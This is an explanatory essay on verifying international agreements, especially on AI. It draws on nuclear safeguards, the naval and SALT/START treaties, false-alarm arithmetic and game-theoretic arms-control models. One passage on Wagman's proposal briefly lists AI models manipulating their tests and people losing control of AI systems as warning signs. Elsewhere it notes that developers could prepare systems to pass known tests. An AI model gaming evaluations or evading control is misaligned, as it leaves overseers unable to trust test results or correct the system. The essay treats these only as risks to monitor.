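# Can international agreements govern a technical problem that is easy to state but hard to verify?

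## What it means for a rule to be easy to state and hard to verify

Many of the promises states make in international agreements are short. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to make biological weapons, and states in climate agreements promise to cut emissions by a stated amount. Proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often contain some version of "deploy only safe AI systems". These rules take seconds to read, but finding out whether a government is keeping one can take inspectors, satellites and laboratories years of costly work, and the answer may still be uncertain.

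*Verification* is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreed rule. *Monitoring* is the narrower task of collecting the information for that judgement. For example, a state is monitoring when it photographs a new building from a satellite, and verifying when it decides whether the building is a missile plant that a treaty forbids. Besides catching cheats, verification deters governments that expect discovery and lets honest governments show that they are honest, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's promises about AI.

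How hard a rule is to verify has little to do with how much is at stake. *AI Verification* (Harack et al., 2026) compares a parent checking that a child has brushed its teeth with a government checking a nuclear-armed rival. The parent can more or less see the answer, while information about the rival may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. Yet some military rules are also easy to verify. The paper notes that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. Promises about intent are among the hardest to verify, because inspectors can observe only conduct, and a promise such as "We will use this laboratory only for defence" is partly a claim about a state of mind.

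### Stating, solving, checking and adopting

When people call a problem hard, they may mean that it is hard to state the problem so that everyone agrees what would count as success, to find a solution, to check a proposed solution, or to check that another party has adopted it. A problem can be very hard in one of these ways and easy in the others.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, can be stated in one line but has not been proved. It says that, apart from a known family of zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the zeta function has real part one half. Where these zeros lie bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have put the statement into a form a computer can read, which did not require a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes adding it to Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, a language in which a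 computer checks every step of an argument.

The Riemann Hypothesis took 167 years to prove, and the proof took a day to check. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with the AI system Claude, on 20 November 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of the language and its library certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof-checking programs, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the argument.

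Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or understand the proof, to check it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files and provides the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. At the time, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still rested the central inequality on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. People could be certain of the proof well before it was explained because it was complete and public, it did not change while they examined it, and the standard for accepting it was fixed in advance.

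Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that relying on one piece of software is risky, so Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. But a checker can confirm only the statement it is given, which may not be the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematics blog Xena, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but allow zero as well as positive whole numbers. The statement still compiles, although it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person has to read it to catch the error.

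The rule "deploy only safe AI systems" is easy to state, but there is no expert-vetted definition of "safe". A definition would need to specify whom the system must be safe for, which misuse it must resist, and how much risk may remain. Without one, two governments could agree to this rule and disagree about every system they later examined. Building a system that meets a demanding definition is also an unsolved research problem. Developers test their systems, but a good result shows how a system behaved in the test, not how it will behave elsewhere.

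Even if a developer could prove that a particular system is safe, a foreign government would still need to know that this system, and no other, is running in the developer's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, because a government could have perfect tests but no way to run them confidentially, or could be unaware of hidden models that it ought to test. Sending inspectors would not help much, because a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025).

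The mathematicians never had to get states to adopt a rule and comply with it, because a theorem is true whether or not anyone adopts it, and no state gains by secretly using a different one.

### Three questions inside "hard to verify"

Checking that a state has adopted a rule involves three separate questions: whether the activity it has reported is as it describes, whether there is activity it has not reported, and whether keeping the rule to the letter achieves the rule's purpose.

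The distinction between *declared* activity, which a state has reported under an agreement, and *undeclared* activity, which it has not, comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Baker and colleagues applied the distinction to AI and divided each category in two. A state can make a false declaration, or it can truthfully declare something the rule forbids and hope nobody notices. Undeclared work can take place in a facility that inspectors know about or in one they don't.

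An agreement has to cover all of these routes, because a government that intends to cheat will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 10% of hidden facilities, the chance of catching a deliberate violator is close to 10%, and spending money to raise the 95% to 99% would barely change that.

Nuclear safeguards show that confirming what a state has declared can fall far short of confirming that it has declared everything. The IAEA defines a comprehensive safeguards agreement as one in which a state accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into weapons. For many years the checks concentrated on what states had declared. In 1991, the discovery of an undeclared nuclear establishment in Iraq showed what that approach could miss. In 1997, the agency's board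 approved a model additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

By 2024, 137 states had both kinds of agreement in force. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material existed. A year later the numbers were 75 and 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Even with stronger access and decades of practice, the agency had completed the harder task of evaluating whether undeclared material existed for only a little more than half of these states.

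Inspectors cannot settle whether a rule serves its purpose, however good their access. As in the Fermat example, a check can be flawless even when the statement being checked is wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that a government might robustly verify that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set mark on a risk test, and still need a separate analysis to learn whether either fact makes anyone safer. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can also prepare a system to pass them while defeating their purpose, which is one reason Harack thinks inspectors may need to keep some tests secret.

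The gap between rule and purpose matters most when an agreement uses a *stand-in*, something countable that states limit because what worries them is hard to observe. For AI, the usual stand-in is compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems and the chips that supply it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main technical arguments for this choice, which are that advanced AI requires compute and that compute on that scale is detectable. Even if both are true, the stand-in can still fail if the danger no longer depends on the amount of compute that inspectors count.

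### Proving that something is absent

A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues remark that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. No comparable demonstration can prove that a state has no such weapon, or that no team anywhere on its territory is doing a certain kind of work.

Inspectors can prove that a hidden facility exists by finding it once, but to prove that none exists they would have to search everywhere it could be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden facility. Inspectors search 80% of the places where it could be and find nothing. If the facility was equally likely to be in any of those places, and the inspectors would certainly have recognised it, the chance that it exists falls to about 2%. But a rival with something to hide would not have chosen the place at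 random. If it knew which 20% the inspectors could not reach and would have built there, the chance is still 10%.

Inspectors can make a rule easier to verify by counting something finite, such as chips or uranium. If they know a country's total stock, the more of it they trace to permitted uses, the less remains for forbidden ones. This fails if the total is wrong, for example because the country produces more in secret.

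Iran shows how this burden falls on the state under inspection. In June 2025 the head of the agency told its governing board (IAEA (2025)) that Iran had a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that without Iran's help on unresolved issues the agency could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. He was saying that the agency lacked the evidence to clear Iran, which is weaker than an accusation. A year later the agency still could not verify the enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, and the European Union blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

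A state can lack this assurance without having broken the rules. The agency also could not draw its broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material, but it found no sign of a proliferation concern there. Other governments have to judge whether a state lacks the conclusion because it is hiding something or because of circumstances it cannot control.

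### What an alarm is worth

Monitoring can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a breach it fails to detect, and a *false alarm* is a signal of a breach that did not happen. Changing a test's sensitivity usually reduces one and increases the other, and test designers can rarely eliminate both.

Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites, of which 2 are in breach. Inspectors have a test that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of clean sites, which sounds like a good test. On average it gives these results:

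| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in breach | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Clean sites | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| All sites | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

Of 6.7 alarms, 1.8 are real, or about 27%. Most are false because clean sites far outnumber those in breach. A pass is much more reliable, since only about 1 in 470 of the sites that pass is in breach.

By the same arithmetic, as an agreement works better and cheating becomes rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If one site in a thousand were in breach, fewer than 2% of the same test's alarms would be real.

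An alarm therefore gives a state reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence for accusing another state of a breach. A government that treated every alarm in the example as proof would accuse an innocent party nearly three times out of four. The accused would have reason to resent the inspections and perhaps to refuse the next one, and other governments would take the accuser's next warning less seriously. Ignoring alarms is no better, because nine-tenths of real breaches trigger one.

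If inspectors apply a second, independent test of the same quality to the flagged sites, about 1.6 true alarms and 0.2 false ones remain, so about 87% of the remaining alarms are real. But the second test also clears a few guilty sites, which raises the share of breaches that escape detection from 10% to 19%. The tests must also fail for different reasons. If a harmless industrial process set off the first alarm, a second instrument that reacts to the same process will repeat the mistake. Baker and colleagues set out steps a verifier could take when findings are ambiguous, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then more intrusive access, and then a demand that the suspect shut down its computing during the inquiry, or a partial penalty. The partial penalty is meant to discourage a government from building a large violation out of many small, deniable ones.

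Reasonable governments can also interpret the same alarm differently. The 27% figure assumes that 2 sites in 100 are in breach. A government that distrusts the accused state and expects 20 in 100 would calculate that about 82% of alarms are real. It would conclude that the alarm probably indicates a violation, while a government that assumed 2 in 100 would conclude that it is probably an error.

They also differ in where the evidence comes from. Much of what a state knows about a rival comes from informants and from *national technical means*, the satellites, seismometers and other instruments it uses to watch another state without its help. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify. If a state publishes its full evidence, it could expose how it got it, and if it publishes a summary, everyone else has to take its word. Rubinstein could tell doubters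 to run the scripts themselves, but an intelligence agency can seldom let others check its evidence that way. More governments will accept evidence from joint inspections, but the inspected state has to let inspectors in, and access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off.

Almost any agreement worth having will therefore leave some doubt about compliance, and governments have often settled for *adequate verification*, meaning verification that is good enough for the stakes. There are three competing views on what states should do when a rule is hard to verify. The first is that verification has to come before agreement, because states will not accept limits that matter to their security until they can check that rivals are complying. The second is that states should limit a stand-in that inspectors can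 count, rather than regulate the thing they fear directly. The third is that regular reporting and a shared interest in the result can be enough to sustain an agreement, even where nobody can check it closely.

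## The case that states will not accept limits they cannot check

When two rival governments agree to limit their weapons and both comply, they save money and are safer. But if one secretly breaks the limit, the other may find out only once it is the weaker side. The more a rival could gain by cheating, the more dangerous it is to guess whether it is complying, so on this view governments need a way to verify compliance before they agree to limits.

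People who want agreements on AI often agree that states will not accept limits they cannot check. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that Washington could give up a strategic advantage if American laboratories slowed down while China carried on at full speed, and that Beijing has the same reason to fear restraint.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that reassures a rival can also help it win a war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often have reached the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat. Distrust alone is not enough to explain it, because inspectors who could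 go anywhere at any time would catch cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. The trade-off makes the case much stronger, because it gives even a state that means to comply a reason to refuse inspection.

### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states. One, the arming state, could build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, wants to prevent this and can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. Over an endless series of periods, they divide something both want, such as territory or influence.

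In each period the monitor either starts a conflict or offers a division. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. If the work succeeds in that period, everyone knows at once, because a state with a new weapon wants its rival to take account of it. If the work fails, the monitor may detect the attempt.

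Without a deal, the arming state builds weapons, and the monitor either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. Both outcomes waste resources that a deal could save. Under a deal, the monitor offers better terms as long as it sees no cheating. If it detects cheating, both sides return to the no-deal outcome.

Suppose the monitor has only its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is possible exactly when

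δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit next period is worth, compared with the same benefit now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | What the two sides together gain from the deal, compared with having none | 1 |
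| k | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.1 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapon | W − V is 3, then 6 |
| V | What the arming state can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon | |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from having the weapon multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the arming state's expected loss from cheating. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for good behaviour, and the arming state loses it if the weapon appears, or if the work fails and the monitor notices.

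If the weapon is worth 3 to the arming state, the right-hand side is 0.44. The left-hand side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ has to be at least 0.36, and a monitor that missed almost two in three failed attempts would still be good enough. If the weapon is worth 6, the right-hand side rises to 0.98, and no monitor would be good enough, because the left-hand side reaches only 0.90 even if the monitor catches every failed attempt.

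The second result comes from an example that falls outside Coe and Vaynman's model. Their online appendix assumes periods so short that λ and k are tiny, but in the example one period of secret work has a one-in-five chance of success. If λ and k were each a tenth as large and nothing else changed, a τ of about 0.09 would be enough even when the weapon was worth 6. Under their assumption, some level of detection short of certainty is always enough. The example with 6 describes a more worrying situation, in which a rival has a good chance of finishing the forbidden work between one look and the next.

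The formula also shows why some limits need closer monitoring than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can verify a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons less strictly than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none. In their model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They think a modest number of false alarms would not change the results much, but a large number would make deals harder to sustain, since a state would gain less from complying if the other side might punish it anyway.

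### When inspectors see too much

If spies and satellites are not good enough, the arming state can raise τ by letting inspectors in. The deal must still pass a version of the first test, with the higher τ and with punishments that reflect what the monitor has learned. It must also pass a second:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

M is the monitor's expected payoff from a conflict in which it uses what the inspectors found. The left-hand side adds up what each side could get by openly breaking the deal, the monitor by attacking with its new knowledge and the arming state by expelling the inspectors and racing to arm. The right-hand side is the total to be divided over all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. If the left-hand side is more than 10, no division of that total can keep both sides in the deal.

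Suppose the two would fight without a deal, and the monitor could expect 7 from the conflict and the arming state 2. S is still 1. If the arming state could expect 5 once it had the weapon, W − V is 3, as in the first example. The second test then fails once M passes about 7.5, so inspections that raised the monitor's prospects from 7 to 8 would wreck the deal, however honest the arming state was.

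A deal has to be transparent enough to satisfy the monitor and secure enough to satisfy the arming state, and sometimes no level of access satisfies both. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspectors learn nothing militarily useful, a deal is always possible and never needs perfect monitoring.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the limit covers. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without touring a country's military bases. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state could do at many bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. The trade-off is also less severe in a country with a free press where civilian firms own the sites, because inspectors learn little there that is new.

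A state may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections as part of any limits on armies and air forces, because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain refused. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. If inspectors had revealed it, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The powers eventually limited large warships, which spies could count, but not land or air forces.

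An independent agency could ease the problem if it reported only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to believe that the agency was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had good reason to doubt the second of these. After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States kept up sanctions, carried out strikes and then invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed and let the United States verify it.

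American intelligence could not verify Iraq's disarmament alone. Iraq had hidden the scale of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Given that record, American analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence of continuing programmes, and in 2002 they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons.

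To settle the matter, inspectors needed to see the places that Saddam most needed to protect. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam's life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

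Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, including captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

The recordings make this a more convincing account of Iraq's motives than the older theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, for which Koblentz found no evidence. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is less certain, because Washington was already trying to remove Saddam and might have continued even with proof that he had disarmed.

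### Technologies that look civilian

Iraq's difficulty came largely from what else was in the buildings. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask how far the technology itself creates this problem. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and they classify technologies by two features. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast civilian versions can become weapons. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Rivals have to inspect a technology more closely if its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and the more integrated it is, the more a close inspection reveals about the rest of the state's military and economy.

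They apply this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so there are 29 episodes in total.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | 16 episodes, including aircraft and warships | 5 episodes, the "dead zone" |

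The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States reached an agreement on only one of these, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

Space technology shows how a weapon can move into the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets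 to check. Three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could disclose too much.

The theory fits this history well, but the wider evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores on both features, yet they put chemical weapons, which have an inspection system, outside the dead zone and biological weapons, which have none, inside it. The outcome seems to have influenced the sorting. They also record that states considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons and failed to agree, but for motor vehicles they record only that there are no agreements. If no state ever sought a limit on motor vehicles, that case is weak evidence about why talks fail.

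### Where AI falls

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from the outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that such access would expose far more than the system under inspection.

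Vaynman and Volpe's data cannot really test whether this argument applies to AI. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, reasoning that states have little to gain from limiting them. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, so much of it would not have qualified for the study under that rule.

What an agreement would limit also matters. The American think tank CNAS (2022) considers a ban on all military AI probably infeasible, but thinks states could prohibit or regulate particular uses. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest governing what states do with AI rather than what they possess. The drawback, they say, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

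An agreement could also cover both civilian and military work, so that nobody would have to tell them apart. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Coe and Vaynman discuss a parallel from between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to stop one another building mechanised armies. Such a ban would have been easier to verify, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of motor vehicles. Declaring a training run would be much less of a burden than giving it up.

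Under a rule like this, AI would look less like cyber weapons and more like aircraft and warships, which states have managed to limit despite their many uses. The risk of disclosure would remain, and Daley warns that better analytical tools could increase it, because software that helps a monitor find violations in a set of records also helps the monitor infer secrets from them.

Political symmetry between the parties may do more than the danger of the weapons to explain how thoroughly a treaty provides for verification. AMC Insights (2026) reaches this conclusion about START I and New START, the two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow that score highest on its measure of verification, at about 59 and 57. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also scores near the top, at about 49, although the parties were hardly equals.

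Current politics give little reason for optimism about new limits. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and nuclear-armed states are putting their effort into deterrence, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). But the paper describes more momentum for cooperation on AI, and suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than others.

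### The sceptics' alternative

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would not try. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they call it a "category error" to apply treaties that count and cap weapons to AI. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find the same inventory both times. They argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent, which are what states compete over, do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the article.)

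They also think a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts would hold American companies to it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. Since China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, they say, it would gain from anything that slowed the United States down.

Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud access to those chips, the tools to make them, and expertise. They also want Washington to deter its rivals and develop AI as fast as possible. A great advantage of this plan is that no rival has to consent to it or admit an inspector.

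But an export ban also depends on checking. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how restricted chips leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing them, and Reuters identified at least eleven Chinese organisations that had sought access to such chips through the cloud. A government that does not know where the chips are will struggle to enforce an export ban, as it would a treaty.

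The history they cite involves enforcement as well as verification. Germany broke the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, but Dodge and Hochberg say the other parties knew and lacked the will to act. Coe and Vaynman add that British and French officials thought the intrusive inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. The treaty's failure is a good reason to worry about enforcement, which better inspections would not fix.

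The sceptics' strongest argument concerns incentives. Daley concedes that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has little reason to accept even mutual warning, let alone a limit. Monitoring becomes attractive when neither side can count on keeping a lead. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten is achievable with the right policies. Nobody knows how much a country could do with AI in that time, so it is unclear whether the hold would last long enough to make an agreement pointless.

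### Enough detection, without trust

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary. That may be true if verification must be certain, but Coe and Vaynman's condition requires less than certainty, and the threshold in the first example was 0.36. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise concludes from the history of nuclear verification that negotiators should avoid worst-case thinking. The level of detection needed depends on how much a cheat would gain and how quickly, so a modest limit may be verifiable even where a sweeping one is not.

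Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that arms control has never rested on blind trust, and that each side needs to judge that the other also benefits. The Soviet Union violated two arms agreements in the 1970s and 1980s, yet the United States still signed major missile treaties with it afterward. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy can also ease, as it did in the mid-1980s, when Soviet leaders decided that they needed less secrecy than they had thought. This helped make intrusive inspections acceptable.

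Wagman applies this thinking to AI. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship or military uses, but neither gains if people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or unusual growth in computing. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work. The governments are at least talking. AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

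Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better choice. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a cheat has more to lose when S is larger. If S doubled to 2 in the earlier example, the detection probability needed for a weapon worth 3 would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06. For a weapon worth 6, it would fall from an impossible 1.11 to about 0.43. A shared fear of catastrophe could raise S if both governments believed an unrestrained race would end badly for them too.

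The two governments could make such a pact without trusting each other, but they would still need information. Growth in computing is the easiest of the warning signs to see from outside. But a government would need to see inside a rival's laboratories, where the secrets are, to know how much of the rival's research is done by AI or whether its models are manipulating their tests. Wagman recognises that evaluators embedded in companies would not by themselves reassure a foreign government.

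## The case for limiting something that can be counted

A government that cannot see inside a rival's laboratories may still be able to count the machines that go into them. Arms negotiators have limited things they can count for a century. They could not check whether a rival was planning a surprise attack or wanted a bomb, so they limited battleships, missile silos and kilograms of uranium.

On this view, a good stand-in is large, slow to change in number, hard to hide and tied to the harm. Monitors can find large objects, and a count stays useful for months if the number changes slowly. If a state cannot do the damage without the stand-in, limiting the stand-in also limits the damage. Negotiators can judge size and visibility by looking at the object. The tie to the harm is harder to judge, because engineers may later find a way to do more damage with the same number of ships or missiles.

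Numerical caps also prevent disputes about what a word means, and treaties often contain them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

### Warships by the ton

In Washington in 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their *capital ships*, meaning battleships and any other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States could eventually have a total of 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers scrapped dozens of ships to comply.

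The governments measured ships by *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but no fuel. Each government told the others the displacement and main dimensions of every capital ship it began to build. Rival navies could count the ships but had to take the reported weights largely on trust.

The treaty placed few limits on smaller ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, recounts that Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. The argument grew so heated that the conference gave up on limiting the number of cruisers each navy could own. Navies were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the rules allowed.

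Britain, the United States and Japan closed this gap in London in 1930. Japan's new limits were 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Gun size determined whether a cruiser counted as heavy or light. Japan gave its Mogami class 6.1-inch guns, so the ships counted as light cruisers, and declared them at 8,500 tons each although they weighed considerably more. After leaving the treaties, it replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

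Cheating of this kind did less damage than Japan's departure. Japan resented its smaller share and refused to extend the limits. Other powers signed a treaty in 1936 that relied partly on advance notice of what each was building. Naval Gazing (2019) describes its "escalator clauses", which let them exceed the limits if an outsider did. Japan then built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons. Rival navies knew that it was building big ships but badly underestimated their size.

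### Missile launchers and the warheads inside them

Missile silos are even easier to count than battleships because they cannot move. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based launchers at 1,054 and 1,618 silos, respectively. They also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Both sides could check these numbers with satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors.

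But the agreement set no limit on bombers or on the number of warheads. The talks had begun a year late, and during that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The negotiators then left these missiles unrestricted. The United States put missiles with three warheads in 550 of its silos, which gave it 1,100 more warheads than single-warhead missiles would have, without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten. Monitors had counted correctly, but the number of launchers was no longer a good measure of how many targets a country could destroy.

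Later agreements tried to count warheads as well.

| Agreement | Main limits on each side | How the parties counted warheads on missiles |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Silos, launch tubes and missile submarines | They did not |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which at most 820 could be land-based missiles with multiple warheads | If a side had tested a missile type with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them |
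| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each missile type |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | The actual number on each missile |

A satellite cannot count the warheads inside a nose cone, but a state can watch a rival's flight tests. The SALT II rule described in EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties* therefore depended on what each side had tested. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but START I used a similar method. The US State Department's *START Treaty* counts each new missile type as carrying the largest number of warheads it has carried in a flight test, so a partly loaded missile counts as full.

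Under New START, the parties counted the warheads that missiles actually carried. An inspector chose a missile, and the host opened it so the inspector could count the objects inside, which were covered to hide their design. According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. Each agreement from SALT I to New START counted something closer to the actual danger, and the most accurate count required the most access.

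Bombers did not fit this method. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an inspector counting actual loads would have found none. The solution was to count each bomber as one warhead, a rule the Arms Control Association calls "somewhat arbitrary". The Federation of American Scientists (2010) objected that each bomber could carry between 6 and 20 weapons. Sixty bombers would therefore count as 60 warheads but could carry between 360 and 1,200. START I's count had been closer to bombers' capacity, though still low. It attributed 10 warheads to each American bomber with cruise missiles and 8 to each Soviet one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NEW START Treaty* (2010).

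Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and data exchanges ended too. Russia said it would still keep to the limits. American satellites could still count Russian silos, but American inspectors could not look inside the missiles.

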